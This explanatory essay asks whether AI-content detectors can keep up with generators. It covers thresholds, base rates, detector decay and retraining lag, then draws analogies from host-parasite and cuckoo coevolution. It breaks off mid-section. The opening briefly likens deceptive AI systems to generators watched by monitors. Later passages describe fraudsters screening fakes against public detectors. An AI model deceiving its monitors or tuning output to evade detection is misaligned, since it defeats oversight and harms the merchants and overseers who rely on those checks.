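# Can AI Detectors Keep Pace with AI Generators?

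## What would it mean for a detector to keep pace with a generator?

An AI generator is a model that produces synthetic content, such as images, video, voices or text. An AI detector is a model that scores how likely an item is to be synthetic. New generators appear every few months, and a detector trained on last year's fakes may miss this year's. The same problem arises with AI systems that behave deceptively. In that case, the generator is the AI system, its output is misleading behaviour, and the detector is a monitor that watches the system.

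Refund claims in online shops show detectors and generators at work on a small scale. China Daily (2025) describes a toy seller in Guangxi, in southern China, whose customer wanted a refund for a plush toy worth 50 yuan (about $7) without returning it. The customer sent a photo in which the toy looked worn and dirty. The seller ran it through an AI detection tool, which found signs of AI generation. Small claims like this can add up. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (Xiao, 2026), a report for the newspaper Workers' Daily, describes a man whom a court in Hunan recently convicted of fraud. He used AI pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit to obtain more than 100 refunds, then resold the fruit. A detector's output does not always decide whether a refund is paid. In the same report, a clothes seller refused a claim after an AI tool indicated that the buyer's photo might be a composite,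 but the platform refunded the buyer anyway.

### From a score to a verdict

Developers train a detector on a large collection of items labeled genuine or synthetic. The model gives each item a score, usually between 0 and 1. The training procedure compares the score with the label and slightly adjusts the model's weights so that synthetic items score higher next time and genuine items score lower. After many rounds, the model responds to whatever features separate the two groups.

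Ideally, those features are traces that generators leave in their output, but they can also be accidents of how the collection was assembled. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested a combination of three existing image detectors and found that the real and fake faces in one test set had such different compression histories that the file header alone could separate them. To limit such shortcuts, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, assembled 1.43 million real and synthetic images and derived the prompt for every fake from a real photograph, so that the two classes show similar subjects. Even a clean collection includes only generators that existed when it was compiled, which is the underlying reason detectors struggle with new ones.

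To turn a detector's scores into decisions, the operator chooses a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. Recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so in choosing one the operator has to balance catching more fakes against wrongly flagging more genuine items.

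Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but can make it miss many more fakes. In *SoK*, Layton, Tucker and colleagues retrained a standard detector of synthetic speech and measured the same model at two thresholds. At 0.5, the usual default, it caught 95.9% of the fakes but wrongly flagged 36.2% of the genuine recordings. At 0.99, it wrongly flagged only 0.99% of the genuine recordings but caught just 53% of the fakes. Which threshold is better depends on the job. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) contrasts a news desk, which may accept many false alarms so that few fakes slip past review, with a service that attributes artworks, which needs a very low false-positive rate because each error labels a human artist's work as synthetic.

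One common way to set the threshold uses only genuine images. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a version with 5,000 genuine images and a maximum false-positive rate of 5%. The method scores all 5,000, sorts the scores from low to high, and places the threshold at the 4,751st, which leaves about 5% of genuine images above it. The threshold then stays fixed for every generator. Since the false-positive rate depends only on genuine images, a new generator cannot change it, and any drop in performance on its images appears as lower recall.

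That holds only while future genuine items resemble the ones in the calibration set. *IdeaLens* (2026), which covers the detection of AI ideas in long-form writing, sets its threshold from 80,000 human documents but still reports the false-positive rate for every new test set, because a threshold tuned on one kind of human writing may be wrong for another. Image detectors have the same weakness. Gushchin and colleagues found that even mild image processing sharply reduced detectors' performance, largely because the detectors began to flag real images. Marketplaces often compress photos on upload, a lawyer told Xiao, so an honest buyer's photo may differ from those used to calibrate the detector.

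Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on a threshold, and they usually use the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC makes detectors easy to compare, but it can mislead in two directions.

A detector can have a high AUC and still be of little use at a strict threshold. Suppose the scores of genuine items and of fakes each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the fakes' curve further to the right. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 would then catch about 75% of fakes at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 50% at a rate of 1%.

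AUC can also stay high while the verdicts become much less accurate. Suppose genuine photos score around 0.1 and fakes around 0.9, but fakes from a new generator score around 0.4. The detector still ranks every fake above every genuine photo, so the AUC is still 1, but a threshold of 0.5 now catches none of the new fakes. Singh and colleagues criticise the habit of reporting results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 because a bad result may mean that the detector can no longer rank fakes above genuine items, or merely that the threshold is in the wrong place. The second fault is much easier to fix. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) tries to fix it by adding a calibration step to nine existing detectors instead of building a new one.

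### Why most flags can be wrong

Recall is measured only on fakes, and the false-positive rate only on real items. A seller looking at a flagged photo wants to know how likely it is to be fake. That probability also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among everything the detector examines.

Take 10,000 photos of which 1% are fake, and a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. There are 100 fakes, and the detector flags 90 of them. There are 9,900 genuine photos, and it flags 5% of those, which is 495. Of the 585 flagged photos, only 90 are fake, or about 15%. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

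share of flags that are right = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

When fakes are rare, the result of this formula depends mostly on the false-positive rate. In the example, raising recall from 90% to 100% would lift the share only from 15% to about 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% while keeping recall at 90% would lift it to about 65%.

Real detectors can do far worse than the example. Layton and colleagues took a speech detector with the best reported results on a leading benchmark and calculated how it would perform in a typical call centre, where very few callers use synthetic voices. In their tests, the detector had a recall of 99.9% and a false-positive rate of 26.9%. Only 1 in 333 flagged calls would be synthetic. This problem did not show up on the benchmark because about 97% of its test recordings were synthetic. They also point out that nobody has measured the base rate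 of deepfakes on the internet, so any estimate of how far to trust a flag depends on an assumed rate.

The base rate also complicates comparisons over time. If fakes in the example rose from 1% to 10% of all photos, the share of flags that were correct would rise to two thirds with no improvement in the detector. That share could rise even while recall fell, so a user might well conclude that the tool was improving when it was falling behind. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is a safer measure of whether a detector is keeping pace.

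### Three meanings of keeping pace

People who disagree about whether detectors can keep up are sometimes answering different questions.

In the most demanding sense, a detector keeps pace if it still works, unchanged, on generators that did not exist when it was trained. An operator who buys a tool and never updates it depends on this. Decay is the accuracy such a detector loses, and researchers have measured it for image and video detectors in particular. Singh and colleagues call it a well-documented weakness that detectors with near-perfect scores on familiar material collapse when the generator changes.

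In a second version, the detector can be retrained, and it keeps pace if it recovers before much harm is done. The retraining lag is the time between a generator's first use and the release of a detector trained on its output. Suppose a marketplace receives 200 fake claims a day and a new generator cuts recall from 90% to 40%. The marketplace then misses 100 more fakes every day. That adds up to 700 over a lag of one week and 6,000 over a lag of 60 days, even if the retrained detector is equally good in both cases. How much a given lag matters also depends on the use. A marketplace may be able to recover a refund later, but a fake recording released the day before an election will have had its effect on voters by the time polls close.

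The third version of the question is whether detection remains possible at all, which depends on the items themselves rather than on any particular tool. A good enough detector could in principle exploit any measurable difference between a generator's output and genuine material, but if no difference is left, even fast retraining cannot help.

A detector can keep pace in one sense but not another, as the results of Gushchin and colleagues show. They tested published image detectors unchanged, then retrained the same designs on their own collection. One test set contained hard cases from 16 generators, including commercial ones that the training images did not cover. On this set, the published version of a detector called DIRE had an AUC of 0.479, no better than guessing. The retrained version reached 0.869. DIRE therefore failed in the first sense and largely recovered in the second, at least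 in a laboratory test that did not account for the lag.

Another detector, AIDE, improved only from 0.501 to 0.578 when retrained on the same images. DIRE's result shows that the fakes evidently still contained differences a detector could use, so one detector's failure after retraining is weak evidence that detection is impossible in principle. Success in the laboratory also does not guarantee success in use. When the researchers compressed, resized or otherwise processed the hard images as well, the best retrained detector reached an AUC of 0.752, compared with 0.550 for the best unmodified one.

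### Generators that change and generators that adapt

A detector can fall behind without anyone trying to defeat it. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) surveys the main families of generators and how developers train them. Most language models learn to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Diffusion models, which produce many of today's AI-generated images, learn to remove noise added to real examples during training. Both kinds of training reward a close fit to real data, and neither involves a detector. When a developer releases a better image model, existing detectors may stop working on its output because the traces they relied on are gone.

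Such change tends to make detection harder, because a closer fit to real data removes differences that detectors rely on. But it isn't aimed at any detector's weak points, and a new architecture may even leave new traces that are easy to find.

The problem changes when the people who use or build generators respond to the detector. A fraudster might make twenty pictures of a broken vase, run each through a public detection tool, and send the shop the one with the lowest score. A developer might use a detector's score to train the generator to produce images that pass. The clothes seller in Xiao's report gave the buyer a list of everything that looked wrong in the photo. The buyer backed down, but a more determined one could have used the list to make a more convincing picture.

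This distinction affects how well test results predict later accuracy. If generators change for reasons unrelated to detection, a detector's record on past releases gives some indication of how it will do on the next. If people adapt generators to evade detectors, deploying a detector changes the fakes it will meet, so its accuracy before release probably overstates its accuracy in use. A widely used detector should also lose accuracy faster than an obscure one of similar quality, because more people have a reason to evade it, whereas under plain drift popularity should make no difference.

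In biology and computing, coevolution is change in which each side's adaptation alters what counts as success for the other. Detectors and generators coevolve only if each adapts to the other. Detector developers routinely retrain on new fakes, so in practice coevolution depends mostly on whether the generator changes in response to detectors or for other reasons.

The clearest case is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one procedure trains both sides together. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the two sides to counterfeiters and police. A generator network turns random noise into an output such as an image. A discriminator network receives both real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to better tell them apart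 and updating the generator to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the value p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the probability densities of x under the real data and under the generator. If the generator matches the real data exactly, this value is ½ everywhere, so the discriminator can only guess and detection has failed in the third sense. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, which no actual GAN has.

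Writers on such races often borrow an image from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that in her country you must run as fast as you can just to stay in the same place. In Red Queen dynamics, a phrase that goes back to a hypothesis by the biologist Leigh Van Valen, each side keeps adapting but only maintains its standing against the other.

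## Which side leads when hosts and parasites evolve together?

Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973 to explain a puzzling pattern in the fossil record. He had data on the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms, according to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Within most of the larger groups, from reptiles to ammonites, the number of survivors fell exponentially with age. If N₀ species start out together and λ is their extinction rate, the number left after t million years is

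N(t) = N₀e^(−λt).

Under what Van Valen called the Law of Constant Extinction, a species that has lasted 20 million years is no safer than a new one. If half of 1,000 species die out in the first 10 million years, another 250 die out in the next 10 million and 125 in the 10 million after that. This is odd because adaptation ought to help species survive. In *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, Solé (2022) asks why modern mammals are just as likely to go extinct as their ancestors of 200 million years ago if evolution leads to improvement.

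Van Valen argued that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are also evolving. If rabbits get faster, foxes go hungry until they get faster too, and then the rabbits lose their advantage. A species therefore has to keep adapting to avoid extinction, even though doing so gives it no lasting advantage.

In 1999, the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky named the rival view the Court Jester hypothesis. It holds that changes in the physical environment, such as climate shifts and asteroid impacts, drive most evolution and extinction, and that these changes occur regardless of the contests between species. Generators that change for reasons unrelated to detection are like these environmental changes, while the Red Queen hypothesis applies when people adapt generators to evade detectors.

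The fossil evidence for Van Valen's law of constant extinction has weakened over time. In *Taxonomic survivorship curves*, Van Valen dismissed almost all the early criticism and conceded only that he had been slightly too lenient about poor data. In December 2025, Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues reconstructed 145 million years of shark and ray history in *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*. They found that young species, especially those under 4 million years old, died out more readily than older ones. They also list earlier studies in which older species were at greater risk among trilobites and younger species among ammonites. The law is therefore not general. Species may still coevolve without it, but the pattern that led Van Valen to the Red Queen hypothesis no longer gives that hypothesis much support.

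Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth (2017), in *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*, tried to accommodate both views using fossils of large mammals from North America, Europe and the Turkana Basin in Africa. Genera tended to peak and start declining when competition was intense (correlations of 0.48 to 0.87), and to disappear when the environment was changing (0.55 to 0.65). But the shortest series had only six time units, and simulated random histories also produced weak correlations of the same sign, so the result is suggestive at best.

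Solé describes another possible reconciliation, in which the Red Queen dominates over short periods and the Court Jester over long ones. Hosts and parasites can change within days or years, so they are a better place to look for coevolution than the fossil record. In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) distinguish three forms of coevolution: escalation, cycling, and what they call a chase, in which one side keeps moving to new traits and the other follows.

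### Unequal stakes and rare enemies

If each side only keeps pace with the other, the Red Queen hypothesis gives no reason to expect either to lead. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs considered what might give one side an advantage. Their best-known suggestion is the life–dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one misses a meal and may still breed. Selection should therefore be stronger on rabbits, and rabbits should out-evolve foxes.

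Unlike a predator, a parasite often has more at stake than its victim. According to Frozen Evolution's *Life-dinner principle*, a parasite that fails against its host generally dies, while an infected host usually suffers only some loss of fitness.

In 1982 Dawkins added the rare-enemy principle, which works in the opposite direction to the life–dinner principle. If predators are scarce, most prey never meet one, so a burdensome or difficult defence brings little benefit however deadly the predator is, whereas every predator has to catch prey. *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* describes the same imbalance for parasitoids, insects whose young develop in or on a host and kill it. Every parasitoid has to overcome a host's defences, but not every host is attacked.

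For decades biologists cited both principles without working out which should win. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put them into one model. There are N_x prey and N_y predators. Each predator makes a attacks per unit of time, and a share p of them succeed. Prey die from other causes at rate μ_x and predators at rate μ_y. Predators also die of hunger at rate b/(ap), so b measures how badly they cope with failed hunts. An animal's fitness is its expected lifespan:

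prey: W_x = 1 / (μ_x + apN_y/N_x)

predators: W_y = 1 / (μ_y + b/(ap)).

The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in p in the animal's favour. Comparing the two sides shows that selection is stronger on prey only if

b < (ap)² × (N_y/N_x) × (μ_y/μ_x).

Suppose each predator makes one attack per unit of time, half of attacks succeed, both background death rates are 1, and b is 0.1. With equal numbers of predators and prey, the strength of selection is 0.67 on prey and 0.33 on predators, as the life–dinner principle predicts. With ten prey for every predator, it is still 0.33 on predators but falls to about 0.10 on prey, because each prey animal is much less likely to be attacked, even though the stakes of a single attack are the same.

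Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so McLean and colleagues conclude that the life–dinner principle holds only "all else being equal" and that other factors easily override it. Their second model gives both species a running speed and lets the speeds evolve. The gap between the speeds often settles at a constant size while both species keep getting faster. When prey are plentiful enough, predators can reach a point where nearly every attack succeeds, but the model never reaches a point where nearly every attack fails. Predators that almost always fail are under strong selection to improve, whereas prey that almost always lose face little pressure to change as long as encounters are rare.

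Fakes and detectors may have a similar imbalance. A fraudster who uses AI pictures has to get past a shop's checks on every claim, but if only 1% of the photos are fake, the shop has less reason to spend money on detection. The comparison is loose because engineers, unlike natural selection, can improve a detector before the losses mount.

### General keys and matching keys

Who leads also depends on what it takes to infect a host. Biologists use two standard models, and they predict different kinds of race.

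The gene-for-gene model comes from work on plant diseases. In its simplest form, every strain of a parasite can infect a susceptible plant, but only a strain with a particular virulence gene can infect a resistant one. That gene lets the parasite infect resistant plants as well as susceptible ones. Once it has spread, a plant with a second resistance gene has an advantage, then a parasite with a second virulence gene, and so on. Flax has 26 known genes for resistance to flax rust, a fungus, and the rust can overcome each of them. If broader infectivity and resistance have no drawbacks, both sides escalate, with later parasites able to infect more kinds of host and later hosts able to resist more kinds of parasite.

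In the matching-allele model, each type of parasite infects one type of host well and others badly, so it does best when that host type is common. Rare host types mostly escape infection, but they lose this advantage as they become common.

MacPherson and Otto (2018), in *Joint coevolutionary–epidemiological models dampen Red Queen cycles and alter conditions for epidemics*, give the equations for two types on each side. Let h be the share of hosts that are type 1 and p the share of parasites that are type 1. Parasites infect matching hosts at rate X and the others at a lower rate Y. The cost of infection to the host is ξ_H, and the benefit to the parasite is ξ_P. When the two types are otherwise alike, the equations simplify to

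dh/dt = −ξ_H (X − Y) h(1 − h)(2p − 1)

dp/dt = ξ_P (X − Y) p(1 − p)(2h − 1).

When most parasites are type 1, the factor 2p − 1 is positive, and the minus sign in front makes type 1 hosts decline. When most hosts are type 1, the factor 2h − 1 in the second equation is positive, so type 1 parasites increase. The factors h(1 − h) and p(1 − p) make change slow when one type is nearly absent.

Take X = 0.6, Y = 0.1 and ξ_H = ξ_P = 1, and start with 80% type 1 hosts and an even split of parasites. The populations then go through this cycle:

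| Time | Type 1 hosts | Type 1 parasites | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | Type 1 parasites spread because most hosts match them |
| 7 | 50% | 80% | Type 1 hosts keep declining because most parasites infect them |
| 14 | 20% | 50% | Type 1 parasites decline for lack of matching hosts |
| 21 | 50% | 20% | Type 1 hosts recover because few parasites infect them |
| 28 | 80% | 50% | The cycle starts again |

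Type 1 parasites peak 7 time units, or a quarter of a cycle, after type 1 hosts. By then the hosts they were adapting to are already declining. The share of encounters in which parasite and host match swings between 40% and 60% and averages 50%, the same as if both populations had stayed evenly split, so evolving has left neither side better off. Computer programs trained against each other can cycle for a related reason.

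These cycles are fragile because their size depends entirely on the starting point, and nothing in the equations restores a cycle after a disturbance shrinks it. The equations also assume that hosts meet parasites at a constant rate, but a real outbreak grows, leaves some hosts immune for a while and dies down. When MacPherson and Otto added those steps, the cycles faded away. An earlier model by Morand and colleagues (1996), in which the parasite castrates its host, did keep cycling, and MacPherson and Otto confirmed that lasting cycles in models of that kind require very damaging infections. The matching-allele model therefore does not show that parasites in general should cycle.

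### Testing one side against its past and future

Parasites may infect half the hosts they meet in both year one and year ten, either because both sides have become much better (escalation) or because they have returned to earlier traits (cycling). A time-shift test can distinguish the two when observation alone can't. Researchers keep samples from different times, alive or dormant, and expose each side to opponents from its own past, present and future.

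Under escalation, parasites should infect hosts from the past most often, present hosts less often and future hosts least often.

Cycling makes the match rate rise and fall in a wave across host generations. In the example above, parasites from time 7 match 68% of the hosts from time 0, 50% of those from time 7 and 32% of those from time 14. These three results look exactly like escalation, but the same parasites match 50% of the hosts from time 21 and 68% of those from time 28, because the old host types have come back. Cycling can therefore easily be mistaken for progress if a time-shift test covers less than a full cycle.

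Pond mud can supply the samples, because eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna*, a crustacean a few millimetres long, can lie dormant in it for decades. So can the spores of *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects the water flea. Decaestecker and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, took mud from a Belgian pond and hatched eggs from successive layers. They exposed the water fleas from each layer to bacteria from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

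Bacteria from the same layer of mud as the water fleas were more infectious to them than older or newer bacteria were. This is hard to explain by escalation, which should have made the newer bacteria more infectious still. In the two-type model, parasites do best against hosts from slightly earlier, but each layer covers several years, so a short lag would not show up. The bacterium seems to have caught up with its host within a few years. Average infectivity changed little through the record, as expected if the hosts kept evolving too.

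Later bacteria did more damage to the water fleas they infected, which shows that one trait can keep rising while who infects whom goes in cycles. Solé considers the study an especially good example because the results fit selection in favour of rare types. Luijckx and colleagues (2013) later crossed water fleas and found that resistance to this bacterium follows the matching-allele pattern. The bacterium also castrates its host, and in the models such severe infection can keep a cycle going. Still, the study covers one pond, and Decaestecker and colleagues inferred the cycling from infection rates without following the frequency of each type directly.

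### Why escalation slowed down

Bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called phages, allow much closer observation, because researchers can freeze a sample every few days and revive it later. For *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, Buckling and Rainey (2002) grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with a phage for several hundred bacterial generations, moving a small part of each culture to fresh medium at regular intervals. They found mostly escalation, in which the bacteria became resistant to a wider range of phages and the phages became able to infect a wider range of bacteria.

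Hall and colleagues (2011), in *Host–parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, analysed the same pair of species over time and found that the escalation slowed while fluctuations became more important. They attributed this to the effect of resistance on growth. Bacteria that resist many phages tend to grow more slowly, and this effect increased as the range of resistance widened. Eventually, bacteria that resisted fewer phages but grew faster did better. Gómez and Buckling (2011) put the same two species in soil, where broad resistance slows growth much more than in rich laboratory medium, and saw fluctuation from the start.

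*Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* (Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues, 2014) tested whether food supply could change a race from one form to the other. The researchers used twelve cultures of bacteria and phages that had evolved in tubes, six in rich medium and six with a tenth of the nutrients. They had moved 1% of each culture to fresh medium every 48 hours, twelve times in all. They isolated 20 bacteria and 20 phages from each of six points in each culture's history, then tested every phage against every bacterium from the same culture, for 14,400 tests per culture and 172,800 in total.

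In rich medium, five of the six cultures showed the escalation pattern, in which phages infected past bacteria better than future ones. A resistant mutant would take over, a phage that could infect it would follow, and the sequence would repeat. In poor medium, only two of the six cultures did this. In three of the others, the bacteria's range of resistance and the phages' range of hosts widened and narrowed with no overall direction. Types with broad ranges also appeared in these cultures, but narrower ones often replaced them.

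Five against two is not a large difference with so few cultures. If nutrients had no effect, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would arise about one time in eight. The average size of the changes in infectivity and resistance was also similar in both treatments, so the evidence for an effect comes from their direction. It is more convincing because the soil experiment gave a result in the same direction and the researchers' mathematical model predicts the shift.

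In that model, hosts with broad resistance reproduce more slowly, and parasites with a broad range infect each host less easily. When resistance slows reproduction severely, both sides keep their ranges as narrow as possible. As this slowdown shrinks, first a stable middle range or a mixture of types appears, then cycles, and finally both sides escalate to the widest possible range. A larger population has a similar effect, because hosts and parasites meet more often and resistance becomes more beneficial. Rich medium both reduces the slowdown and increases the population, so the experiment could not separate the two causes, but in the model either is enough to produce escalation.

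An earlier study had tested the same cultures as whole populations and found only that nutrients sped up escalation. A few bacteria or phages with a broad range can make the whole population look broad, which hid the fluctuations. Average scores for detectors could mislead in the same way. A detector may score well across many generators because a few are easy to recognise, so a user can learn little from the score about how it performs on the rest.

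### When snakes outran newts

In some arms races, one side gets so far ahead that the other no longer matters to it. The rough-skinned newt of western North America has tetrodotoxin in its skin, a poison that blocks the sodium channels that nerves and muscles need to work. One newt can carry enough to kill several people. Common garter snakes eat the newts anyway, and their resistance to the poison is a textbook example that Frozen Evolution's *Coevolution often resembles an arms race* also uses.

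*Phenotypic mismatches reveal escape from arms-race coevolution* (Hanifin et al., 2008) compared newt toxicity with snake resistance at sites along the Pacific coast. The most poisonous newts and the most resistant snakes tended to live in the same regions, which fits escalation. But at more than a third of the sites, newts and snakes were so badly matched that neither could be exerting much selection on the other. The snakes were ahead at all of these sites. Some could eat the most toxic local newt with little effect, so a slightly more toxic newt would have been no better protected.

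The life–dinner principle would have predicted a lead for the newts, but a snake that eats too toxic a newt can die, so its life is at stake too. Brodie and Brodie (1999) had argued that predators may not coevolve with their prey at all unless the prey is dangerous. The snakes may also have had an easier route, since a few changes to a sodium channel can greatly increase resistance, and the newts may have no equally quick way to become more toxic.

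Later work raised doubts about how much the newts were adapting to the snakes. *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey population structure* (Hague et al., 2020) found that snake resistance closely followed the toxicity of local newts, as expected if snakes adapt to newts. Newt toxicity depended more on how closely related the newt populations were than on how resistant the local snakes were. Matching traits can therefore arise when one side does most of the adapting.

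### What decides the lead

Parasites usually have shorter generations than their hosts, which gives them more chances to adapt in the same time. Veller and colleagues (2017) found that faster evolution is always an advantage between enemies. In McLean and colleagues' running-speed model, though, either predator or prey could lead, and the leader was not necessarily the species with the shorter generations. In models of partners that benefit each other, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that the slower-evolving species could end up with the larger share of the benefits, which they called the Red King effect.

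A large population can both speed up and slow down adaptation. It produces more mutants, so a useful one is likely to appear sooner. But when prey greatly outnumber their predators, each prey animal meets a predator less often, so a useful mutation spreads more slowly. Which effect is larger depends on whether a species' adaptation is limited more by a shortage of useful mutations or by weak selection for them.

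The supply of variation matters as well as the strength of selection. Selection can only work on differences that parents pass on, and Brodie and Brodie argued that strong selection may use those differences up. If so, the side with the most to lose could eventually evolve more slowly, because it is under stronger selection.

The effect of trade-offs on which side leads is the hardest to predict. Dawkins and Krebs assumed that trade-offs would not change the two sides' relative speed, and McLean and colleagues left them out of their models. The bacteria and phages show that trade-offs can turn escalation into cycling, and they could well change which side leads too if one side gives up more than the other for the same improvement. Unequal stakes alone are a poor guide to which side evolves faster. Research on food webs, which McLean and colleagues cite, finds that traits for catching food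 typically evolve much faster than traits for avoiding capture, even though the prey's life is at stake.

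## What do birds and brood parasites show about forgery and recognition?

Brood parasites and their hosts compete over a forgery, which makes them a closer match for generators and detectors than foxes and rabbits, which compete on speed, or newts and snakes, which compete on poison and resistance to it. A brood parasite lays its eggs in another species' nest and leaves the owners to raise the young. Many of these birds lay mimetic eggs, which resemble the host's own, and many hosts throw out eggs that look wrong.

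The best-known brood parasite is the common cuckoo. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how a female visits the nest of a small bird such as a reed warbler, removes one egg and lays her own in its place, all in less than ten seconds. The cuckoo chick usually hatches first and, still blind, pushes everything else out of the nest. The warblers then feed it for about five weeks, while it grows to six times their weight.

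Davies and Brooke put model cuckoo eggs in reed warbler nests to find out what makes the warblers reject an egg. The warblers were more likely to reject an egg that looked unlike theirs, one that appeared at dawn instead of in the afternoon, or one that arrived before they had started laying. They also rejected more eggs when they saw a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. Real cuckoos avoid these triggers by laying an egg that resembles the host's, very quickly, in the afternoon, after the host has started laying. The evidence that hosts have adapted too is that species cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely reject odd eggs.

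### When it pays to accept a forgery

A host can mistakenly accept a foreign egg or reject one of its own, and a stricter rule for accepting eggs makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. In 1989 the biologist Hudson Kern Reeve published a general model of this tradeoff for animals that have to tell relatives or nestmates from strangers, and biologists also apply it to eggs.

Suppose an egg differs from the host's memory of its own eggs by an amount d, and the host rejects any egg for which d is above a threshold t. Let q be the chance that an egg is foreign, A the cost of accepting a foreign egg, and R the cost of rejecting one of its own. Let f(d) and g(d) describe how often foreign eggs and own eggs differ by d. The best threshold is then the value of t at which

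q · A · f(t) = (1 − q) · R · g(t).

At this point, a slightly stricter rule would lose as much by rejecting the host's own eggs as it would save by removing foreign ones. The host should be stricter when parasites are common or do a lot of damage, and more lenient when rejecting its own eggs does more harm. If the mimicry is very good, f and g overlap so much that the right-hand side may be larger at every threshold, in which case the host does best to accept every egg.

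Davies gives figures for reed warblers faced with mimetic eggs. A pair that accepts every egg keeps all 4 of its own in a clean nest but loses everything in a parasitised one. A pair that checks its eggs picks the wrong one 30% of the time. In a clean nest, each such error costs it 1.2 eggs on average, so it keeps 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64. In a parasitised nest, the cuckoo has already removed one egg, and the pair breaks another half an egg on average while ejecting the cuckoo's. It therefore keeps 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75. Checking costs 0.36 eggs in a clean nest and gains 1.75 in a parasitised one, so it pays only if the parasitism rate is above

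0.36 / (0.36 + 1.75) = 17%.

Davies rounds 3.64 to 3.6 and gets 19%. The result depends heavily on how often the warblers pick the wrong egg. With the other figures unchanged, the same calculation gives:

| Share of checks that go wrong | Parasitism rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 8% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 32% |

Better mimicry therefore gets more cuckoo eggs past the hosts that check, and it leaves fewer hosts with anything to gain by checking.

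The warblers' behaviour roughly fits the model. Across Britain, cuckoos parasitise about 6% of reed warbler nests, well below the critical rate, and the warblers accepted 97% of mimetic artificial eggs. When the researchers also placed a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection rose to 56%. A warbler that sees a cuckoo at its nest has good reason to suspect parasitism but can't be certain, because cuckoos sometimes inspect a nest without laying.

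The warblers also adjust their defences over the years. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, the parasitism rate fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the share of nests at which warblers rejected model eggs that did not resemble their own fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this decline too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably responding to the lower risk. He told the University of Cambridge that most reed warblers have only one or two summers to breed, so throwing out one of their own eggs is a serious loss.

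### Late defences and defences that do not pay

Many hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. The dunnock, a small brown bird that lays plain blue eggs, is one of the cuckoo's favourite hosts in Britain, and it doesn't reject the cuckoo's pale brown, spotted eggs.

There are two main explanations for why some hosts accept parasitic eggs. The biologist Stephen Rothstein argued that rejecting them would benefit the host, but the necessary mutation has not yet appeared or spread. The other explanation is that acceptance is an equilibrium, because rejecting would harm the host more than it helped.

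Davies concludes that some hosts that accept parasitic eggs are lagging, meaning their defences are still evolving, while others are at equilibrium, meaning acceptance serves them at least as well as rejection. Cowbirds are brood parasites of the Americas, and their long-standing hosts reject more strongly than newer ones do, as expected if defences take time to evolve. His calculations also suggest that many accepting hosts would do better to reject. But some hosts do lose a lot by rejecting. In Australia, a long breeding season makes parasitism less harmful, presumably because a pair has time to try again. Some cuckoos may also enforce acceptance by destroying the nests of hosts that reject their eggs, an idea biologists call the Mafia hypothesis.

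By this arithmetic, reed warblers that accept mimetic eggs at a parasitism rate of 6% are probably doing the best they can, because the eggs are hard to tell apart. The dunnock's acceptance of cuckoo eggs is harder to explain this way. If it mistook a brown spotted egg for a blue one 5% of the time, and its other losses were like the warbler's, checking would benefit it at any parasitism rate above 2.5%. It is parasitised about as often as hosts that do reject eggs, so it more likely hasn't evolved a defence yet.

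The same distinction applies to a shop that keeps refunding buyers who send fake photos. Its detector may be out of date, in which case a newer one will help. Or the shop may have worked out that accusing honest customers costs more than paying a few fraudsters, which is likely when fakes are rare. In that case, it will keep paying until fakes become more common or its checks make fewer mistakes. An observer can't tell which is happening from a low rate of caught fakes.

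### Why hosts feed the wrong chick

Even hosts that are good at rejecting eggs usually accept the cuckoo chick, although it looks very different from their own young. Arnon Lotem offered an explanation in *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993), starting with how hosts learn what their own eggs look like. If a cuckoo lays in a bird's first nest, the clutch still contains several of the bird's own eggs. The bird learns those along with the cuckoo's, and at worst it keeps accepting that type of cuckoo egg.

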